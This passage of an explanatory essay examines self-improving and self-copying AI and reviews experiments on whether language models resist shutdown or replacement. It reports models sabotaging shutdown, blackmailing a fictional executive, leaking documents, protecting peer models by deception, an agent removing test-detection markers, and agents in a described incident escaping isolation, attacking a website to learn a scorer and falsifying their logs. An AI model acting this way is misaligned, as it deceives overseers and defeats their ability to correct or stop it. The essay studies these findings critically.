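This assumes that the check works. Damage after a machine has passed could disable its checking routine, so it would be safer for other machines to test each copy again before switching it on. A checksum also covers only information, so if a factory makes its new moulds from its old ones, a worn mould can pass on its defects even when the tape is perfect, unless the factory measures its parts against an outside standard.

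A plain checksum doesn't stop deliberate changes either, because whoever alters the file can calculate a new checksum. To prevent such changes, engineers use digital signatures. The developer signs each approved version with a secret key, and the hardware runs only versions with a valid signature. Rana and Singh want developers of powerful agents to sign every variant and be able to revoke it. They also propose banning agents from acquiring cloud computing by themselves, and recording the ancestry of each agent's instructions, memories and tools. They think regulators should ask whether a system can "become a lineage" as well as how capable it is.

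A cryptographic signature shows that the holder of the key approved a change, but not that the change is safe. Machines that improve themselves change on purpose, and a checksum shows only whether two files are the same, so it can't test whether an improved machine will still let people switch it off. Owners would have to forbid self-improvement or find another way to test for this.

Engineers could in principle keep control by requiring a mathematical proof that each change a system makes to itself preserves its passivity. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a similar theoretical program, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial by a given measure. A proof of passivity would need an exact definition of passivity, and nobody has one that applies to a large neural network acting in the world. A theorem by the logician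 Henry Rice also rules out any general procedure for deciding whether every possible program has such a property. Engineers can still prove things about programs designed with proof in mind, but modern AI models aren't built that way.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

The best-known practical version is the Darwin Gödel Machine. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that it uses benchmark tests instead of proofs. It starts with an agent that uses a language model to write software. The system picks an agent from an archive, has it modify its own code, tests the new version on programming problems, and adds that version to the archive if it still works. The language model itself stays the same. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that the share of problems solved in one set of real programming problems rose from 20% to 50%.

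Müller and colleagues cite this system as evidence that AI development is moving closer to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry points out that people chose the programming tests, and that the tests largely determine which agents reproduce. The agents also can't change how the system maintains its archive or picks parents. This is breeding by the usual definition, even though the agents redesign themselves.

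Later systems give the agents more freedom. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by both its own score and its descendants' performance. Dairy farmers similarly judge a bull by how much milk his daughters give. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the agents can also rewrite the procedure they use to propose improvements.

| System | What the machine can change | What people fix |
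|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (2003, theoretical) | Its own software, including the part that searches for proofs | The measure of benefit |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Its agents' code | The tests, the archive and the rule for picking parents |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) | Its agents' code | The tests, and a rule that favours agents with successful descendants |
| Hyperagents (2026) | Its agents' code and the procedure for improving it | The overall structure of the search, which comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine |

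So far, machines have taken over much of the variation but little of the selection, which supports Boudry's view of present methods. But choosing the test doesn't ensure that the winners have the trait people wanted. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that was supposed to stop falsely claiming to have used software tools. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that researchers used to detect those claims.

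Lo and Zhao use a simple model to show why faster improvement doesn't help with this. Each individual takes one of two actions, and only one of them succeeds in any given generation. If the first action succeeds with probability p, a population grows fastest when a share p of its members choose it. If a share f choose it instead, the population loses this much growth per generation:

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

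Lo and Zhao simulated a shift in p from 0.4 to 0.6, with only one individual in 10,000 already suited to the new conditions. Selection alone took 145 generations to eliminate 99% of the loss. This fell to 22 generations when individuals could also learn and pass on what they learned, and to about four when each individual also tried ten variants of itself every generation and kept the best.

Suppose the test rewards agents for getting close to 0.5 instead of the correct 0.6 (an illustrative figure). The agents quickly reach 0.5 and stay there, which reduces their growth by about 2% per generation (0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020). Trying more variants only gets them to 0.5 sooner. Natural selection eventually corrects the mistake because the rare individuals at 0.6 multiply slightly faster, but they would need roughly 450 generations to make up half the population.

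That correction happens only because, in the model, the behaviour that leaves the most copies is also the behaviour people want. The two could easily conflict when people want passivity. A faulty test for passivity would let through some machines that avoid being stopped, and if those machines leave more copies, natural selection would make them more common.

### Computer viruses

Programs have been copying themselves without permission since the early 1980s, and Boudry considers computer viruses the closest existing thing to feral AI. Virus writers and security companies have fought each other for decades without a truly catastrophic result.

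Some of these programs are very hard to get rid of. The Morris worm, which spread to several thousand computers in 1988, checked whether each new machine already had a copy. Its author expected administrators to fake a positive result, so he had the worm install itself anyway one time in seven, and the extra copies brought many computers to a halt. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers from 2008 onwards, and hundreds of thousands still had it about a decade later, long after its makers appeared to have abandoned it.

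Yet there is little sign that computer viruses evolve major new abilities without human help. Some change their code with every copy to evade security software, but they keep doing the same things. Occasionally one virus infects another and creates an accidental hybrid. Almost all the important innovations have come from people, because a random change to ordinary software usually breaks it.

An AI agent that can program could make useful changes to its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that language models can make changes to an agent's code that work and sometimes improve it. If a self-copying program could do the same to itself outside the laboratory, the record of computer viruses would be a poor guide to what happened next. However, a virus can hide in a few kilobytes on a cheap laptop, while a capable AI model needs a very large file and powerful chips, so its copies would be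 easier to find and more expensive to run.

### Machines that nobody attends to

People can also lose control of selection by not paying attention. In 2015 the researchers Jonathan Koomey and Jon Taylor examined a sample of about 4,000 servers and found that around 30% had done no useful work for at least six months. These servers stayed in place without resisting anyone, because their owners had forgotten about them or hadn't bothered to check.

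Imagine a self-maintaining factory whose owners have died or gone bankrupt. Its last orders are to keep running, improve its efficiency, and build another factory whenever it has enough material. It would stop if anyone told it to, but nobody does. Moravec's orphaned companies in space are in much the same position.

If passivity is part of the design, as in the machines LeCun proposes, the factory and its descendants should stay passive as long as that part of the design remains intact. Exact copying could preserve it indefinitely, though the factories might still displace people by using up land and energy. But Omohundro's argument implies that a factory that can plan and has an open-ended job already has a reason to keep people away from the off switch, even without evolution.

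On the domestication view, passivity will fade if the factories can vary. They would become feral once nobody chose which designs they copied, even if they never left their sites. Fish that live in dark caves have repeatedly lost their eyes, partly because blind fish do no worse there than sighted ones. A factory's response to stop orders could disappear in a similar way if nobody ever gave them. An improvement that happened to remove the response would not put the factory at a disadvantage, and one that also made the factory harder to dismantle might spread.

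Designers could require each factory to get a new signature from its owners every year and to stop if none arrived. Factories whose owners had died or gone bankrupt would then shut down by default. But if one in a million had a faulty expiry check, about one out of a million such factories would keep running, and its copies might inherit the fault. Each new factory would therefore have to verify its expiry check before starting. Even then, owners who found the yearly renewal tedious could have another AI system sign for them, and the factories would keep running without human oversight.

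## Whether present AI systems show a drive to survive

Owners would need fewer of these safeguards if machines had no inclination to keep running. No self-maintaining factory exists to test, but since 2025 researchers have threatened dozens of language models with shutdown, replacement or simulated death. Many acted to prevent it, some in most runs. It is harder to establish whether they did so to survive, because a model can have several other reasons to avoid shutdown.

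### What would count as evidence

A model might keep working after a shutdown order because it is trying to finish its task, or because it can't tell which of two conflicting instructions to follow. It might be imitating a character, since language models learn by predicting text and fictional AIs often resist shutdown. Or it might be protecting its goal rather than itself. Experimenters can test each explanation by making a change that should end the resistance if that explanation is right.

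| Change to the experiment | Resistance should stop if the model was only... |
|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | trying to finish the task |
| The instructions say that shutdown takes priority | unsure which instruction to follow |
| Nothing in the prompt resembles a story about an AI in danger | playing a part |
| A successor will pursue the same goal | protecting the goal |

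If a model kept resisting after all four changes, its resistance would be hard to explain without a drive to stay in operation for its own sake. But a model that stops resisting may still have a weak drive of this kind. It may follow an explicit order because its drive to obey is stronger.

A model that avoids shutdown only to finish a task also has a survival drive in the broad sense, but the drive ends when the task does.

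### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI. In 2025 it reported that OpenAI's o3 model often sabotaged its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a later, larger version in which Palisade asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting shutdown if it managed to answer later problems anyway. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

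Palisade then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction said to comply even if this interfered with its task, and it fell to 2% only when the instruction put shutdown above everything else.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda rebuilt the experiment to find out why models behave like this. They ran five versions of it, each 1,000 times, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

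| Version | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown after the task is finished | 100% |

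OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

The 7% figure looks worse than it is because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only tried to hand in its answers early. Palisade counted only successful resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. In the second version, whenever Gemini failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or avoid losing its work. In 89% of these failures, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

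These results fit the earlier formula for preventing shutdown, because an agent that cares only about its task gains nothing by staying on once the task is done. They are also good evidence against a strong drive to survive, since the threat of being wiped made no difference. But they can't rule out a weak or rare one. A model that resisted shutdown in 0.3% of runs would have about a 5% chance of never resisting in 1,000 runs (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that their results are consistent with a mild preference for self-preservation, and that resistance might return if the set-up changed.

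They also tried Palisade's instructions, found them less effective than their own, and took this as further evidence that the behaviour depends on wording. A member of the Palisade team replied that there is little to argue about, because Palisade never claimed to have found a general survival motive and also attributes the resistance largely to a push to complete the task. The researcher added that the team found the behaviour on roughly its second attempt, so it hadn't searched through hundreds of prompts for an alarming result. It is not surprising that some other prompt makes the behaviour go away.

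People still disagree about what a push to complete tasks implies. A reader of the Google DeepMind analysis argued that the models had followed exactly the logic of instrumental convergence and that an explicit order had merely outweighed it. Developers can't write an order against every useful but unwanted step a model might take. One of the researchers replied that they thought the experiment gave evidence only of a narrow kind of convergence, in which a model works out that shutdown would stop it from doing its current task. The researcher distinguished this from a general kind, in which training has led a model to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The reader answered that the general kind isn't needed, because a model that thinks harder will notice that staying in operation helps with many more tasks.

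The experiment can't settle this, since both views predict its results. But in a self-maintaining machine with an open-ended job, the narrow kind of survival drive may be enough to cause trouble.

Thorstad is more concerned with catastrophe, and points out that the models had no reason to think anything serious depended on their stopping. He also regards the problem as largely confined to Grok 4, but that is true only of the runs where the models were told to comply. Without that instruction, all three of the most capable models resisted nearly every time.

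### Blackmail to avoid replacement

In the experiments that attracted the most attention, models faced replacement. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it disclosed that the model had blackmailed a fictional supervisor to avoid being shut down. *Agentic misalignment* (2025) describes similar tests that Anthropic then ran on 16 models from several developers. Each model played an AI agent that handled a company's email. It could learn from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair.

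In one version, Anthropic told the model to serve American interests, and the replacement had opposite goals. In another, it gave the model no goal, and the emails said the replacement had the same priorities but performed better. Anthropic ran each model 100 times in each version.

| Model | Blackmail when the successor has opposite goals | Blackmail when the successor has the same goals |
|---|---|---|
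| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing the executive when its successor would carry on the same work, as an agent protecting a goal would. Claude Opus 4's behavior hardly changed, so protecting a goal doesn't easily explain it. None of the models used blackmail when they faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals.

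This is the best evidence from 2025 for a drive to survive, but the models' written reasoning varied. In some cases it included doubts that the successor had the same priorities, or distrust of the executive because of the affair. In others it included the argument that the model had served the company well, so shutting it down must be bad for the company. In a few it went straight to statements like "Self-preservation is critical". Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the set-up, and thought it was probably a combination.

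The models also did harm when their survival wasn't at stake. In another test, the company guaranteed that it wouldn't replace or restrict the model but took a new direction that conflicted with the model's goal. All 16 models leaked confidential documents to a competitor, at rates from 4% to 100%. In a much more contrived test, nine out of ten models were sometimes willing to let the executive die when that would prevent their replacement.

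Anthropic also tried adding rules to the prompt, including one against using personal affairs as leverage. With these rules, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate in the version with opposite goals fell from 96% to 37%. This differs slightly from the second test in the first table, because the rules prohibited one way of resisting but didn't order the model to accept replacement.

The rates don't show how often models would do this in ordinary use. Anthropic repeatedly adjusted the scenario to make two of its own models misbehave, and removed the honest alternatives, for example by making the rest of the board unreachable. When it published the results, it knew of no case outside a test. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes critics who go further, including Wyatt Walls, who pointed to a test suggesting that the self-preservation depended on a single line of the prompt about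 the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. Walls thought it fairly obvious what that line hinted at, but also worried that one line could make so much difference, since many real prompts will be badly written. Thezvi replies that people will routinely give models prompts like this.

### Acting a part

Bengio suggests that models pick up self-preservation from human writing. This could mean that they acquire the motive itself, or that they learn how stories about threatened machines usually continue. An email agent that discovers an affair and a plan to shut it down at 5 p.m. in the same inbox is in a situation much like those stories.

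An essayist replying to a reader of the Human Progress newsletter took the second view, citing Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind. The same model resists shutdown in one set-up and complies perfectly in another, depending on the wording. The essayist thought this looked much more like sophisticated role-play than instrumental convergence, and saw no sign of an objective that a model defends over time and in different contexts. Boudry would expect this, since he thinks nothing has given these models a desire to survive.

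Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or in real use before acting, and ran this version of the experiment 500 times. The model resorted to blackmail in 55% of the about 107 runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of the about 324 runs where it stated that it was in a test. If it had been misbehaving because it knew the scenario was fictional, it should have resorted to blackmail more often when it stated that it was in a test.

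But this doesn't refute the role-play explanation. A model playing an AI in danger would also say that the danger was real. And because the model sorted the runs itself, whatever made it call a scenario real in a particular run may also have made blackmail more likely. Anthropic adds that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reaches its answer.

A blackmail email does the same harm to the executive who receives it whether the model was playing a role or had a lasting motive to survive, but the difference matters for prevention. If models are imitating examples in their training data, developers can change those examples, whereas a model with a lasting motive might look for another way to survive.

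Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think that researchers studying AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, draw conclusions too easily. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers attributed human traits to their animals too readily, relied on anecdotes, and had no strong theory of what they were looking for. For example, the psychologist Herbert Terrace taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim and at first believed that Nim was forming sentences. When he studied the videotapes, he found that Nim was often repeating signs his teachers had just made. A prompt full of hints about survival could mislead AI researchers in much the same way.

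The comparison is fairest when applied to the single transcripts that spread on social media. Palisade and Anthropic, by contrast, counted outcomes, and Anthropic used control conditions. The complaint about theory is harder to answer, and the Palisade researcher largely agrees with it. Experiments like these prove that a behaviour exists, but nobody yet knows how to use them to explain what motivates a model and when.

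### Starvation in a simulated world

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation in which the threat to agents is hunger rather than an operator. It resembles Sugarscape, a well-known model from the 1990s in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. Each agent is run by a language model, loses energy at every step, and dies when it has none left. It can eat, share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt includes these rules but no instruction to stay alive.

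When food was plentiful, agents run by GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially. But reproduction was one of the actions they could choose, and the number of agents would probably also have grown if they had picked actions at random.

In a harsher test, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with little energy and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game," GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

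All these rates are multiples of a sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. In that case, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 8% of the time.

In a third test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. When the route was safe, GPT-4o always headed for the treasure. When the route crossed a poison zone that would soon kill the agent, GPT-4o headed for it in only a third of trials. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went ahead, but on average they got only about half as far as on the safe route, which suggests that they died on the way. The agents that turned back may not have lost any treasure by doing so, because they might have died before they could bring it back.

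Masumori and Ikegami call their results the first empirical evidence of genuine survival instincts in such agents, and attribute them to the survival-oriented reasoning that runs through human writing. However, when an agent dies in the simulation, GPT-4o keeps running. The prompts also contained many hints about survival. They referred to dying and killing, and at each step they listed the agent's age in "steps survived", its descendants and who had attacked it. One agent wrote in its notes about the viability of its colony, though the rules don't mention colonies. The experiment shows that some models will act out a struggle for survival when placed in a situation that resembles one.

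### Tests on newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments. In April 2026, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues tested 23 models with an ordinary business decision instead of a dramatic story (*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*). They asked whether a company should replace its present AI system with one that scores slightly better on standard tests. Each model answered 1,000 such cases twice, first as the system in use and then as the proposed replacement, with both systems' scores unchanged. They counted a case as self-preservation if the model advised keeping the old system when it was the old system, and switching when it was the new one.

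Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of cases. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 78% for a version of Grok 4 Fast that answers without reasoning first. Newer models weren't always less biased. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a rate of 20%, while GPT-5.2 had a rate of 61%. The models typically invented costs of switching when they were the system in use and dismissed the same costs when they were the replacement. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than two percentage points better, which made the case for switching debatable. It persisted even when keeping the old system created a security risk.

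The design is weak because a replacement not yet in use has no operation to preserve. A model that argues for whichever side it is assigned would score 100% even if it didn't care about survival. The scores therefore measure loyalty to an assigned role, and a survival drive is only one possible cause of that loyalty.

The bias shrank when Migliarini and colleagues described the new system as a continuation of the old one, as it should if the model identifies with something that can outlast a particular version. It also shrank when models reasoned for longer. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b went from 70% at its lowest reasoning setting to 38% at its highest. If these models were working out that survival serves their goals, as in Omohundro's argument, more reasoning should have strengthened the bias, so it looks more like a habit that careful reasoning partly corrects.

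In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), another group of researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that all eight sometimes acted to save another model from shutdown. The researchers gave each model a task that could lead to the other model's shutdown, and told it only that the other model existed and how the two had interacted before. The models' responses included giving misleading information, interfering with the shutdown and trying to save a copy of the other model's weights. The rates of such behavior reached 99% in some conditions and were higher when the other model had been cooperative. Models also protected themselves more when another model was present.

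Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the work, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention protecting anyone (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). Some models protected another model only when they thought nobody was watching.

The model may have protected the other model because loyalty to a helpful colleague is very common in the human writing that models learn from. Trying to complete the task doesn't explain the behavior, because protecting the other model got in the way of the task. A drive for self-preservation doesn't explain it either, at least directly, since the model gained nothing for itself. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication, confirmed that models do more for cooperative peers. It also found that some models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, openly refused the task, calling the shutdown unethical or at times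 treating the other model as sentient.

An open refusal is much less worrying than a secret rescue, because the person in charge knows about it and can get the job done another way. Either could be a problem for Boudry's expectation that docile AI systems will hunt down feral ones, since the docile systems would have to be willing to switch other systems off.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did far more damage than anything in these experiments, but a drive to survive seems to have had little to do with it. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

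OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent must retrieve a piece of data by exploiting a specified weakness in a program. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

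Many of the agents with impossible tasks tried to get a passing score anyway. They soon had a shortcut to the data, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the shortcut would have been enough.

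LeCun's comment that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do is only partly right. They were pursuing a passing score, but METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside the scope of their tasks. They joined in because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that could help the group but were likely to ruin their own task, and in a number of cases they crashed or ended their own runs. Others recruited volunteers, sometimes with considerable pressure. One recruiter argued that the agent it was addressing could no longer get a good score, while the results might save hundreds of others. Agents with a strong drive to keep themselves running would have been unlikely to volunteer.

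The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small alterations. Whenever agents explained this in their reasoning, the stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but a false record misleads a human inspector just as well.

OpenAI describes one of the models involved, an internal one, as highly persistent. This fits the worry that buyers who select for persistence may also get rule-breaking. But it was a single incident, and METR didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

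METR inferred the agents' motives from what they wrote, and its investigators had to rely on sometimes unreliable AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. The investigators didn't try to find out whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. ExploitGym doesn't involve an order to shut down, so the incident can't show how the agents would have responded to one.

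The attack does illustrate Bostrom's point that software with many copies has little reason to protect any one of them. The agent that started the main message board passed its research to a later agent with the same task, which then directed much of the work. Other agents arranged for information to reach the group after their own runs ended. Stopping one of these agents would probably have been easy but would have made little difference to the attack.
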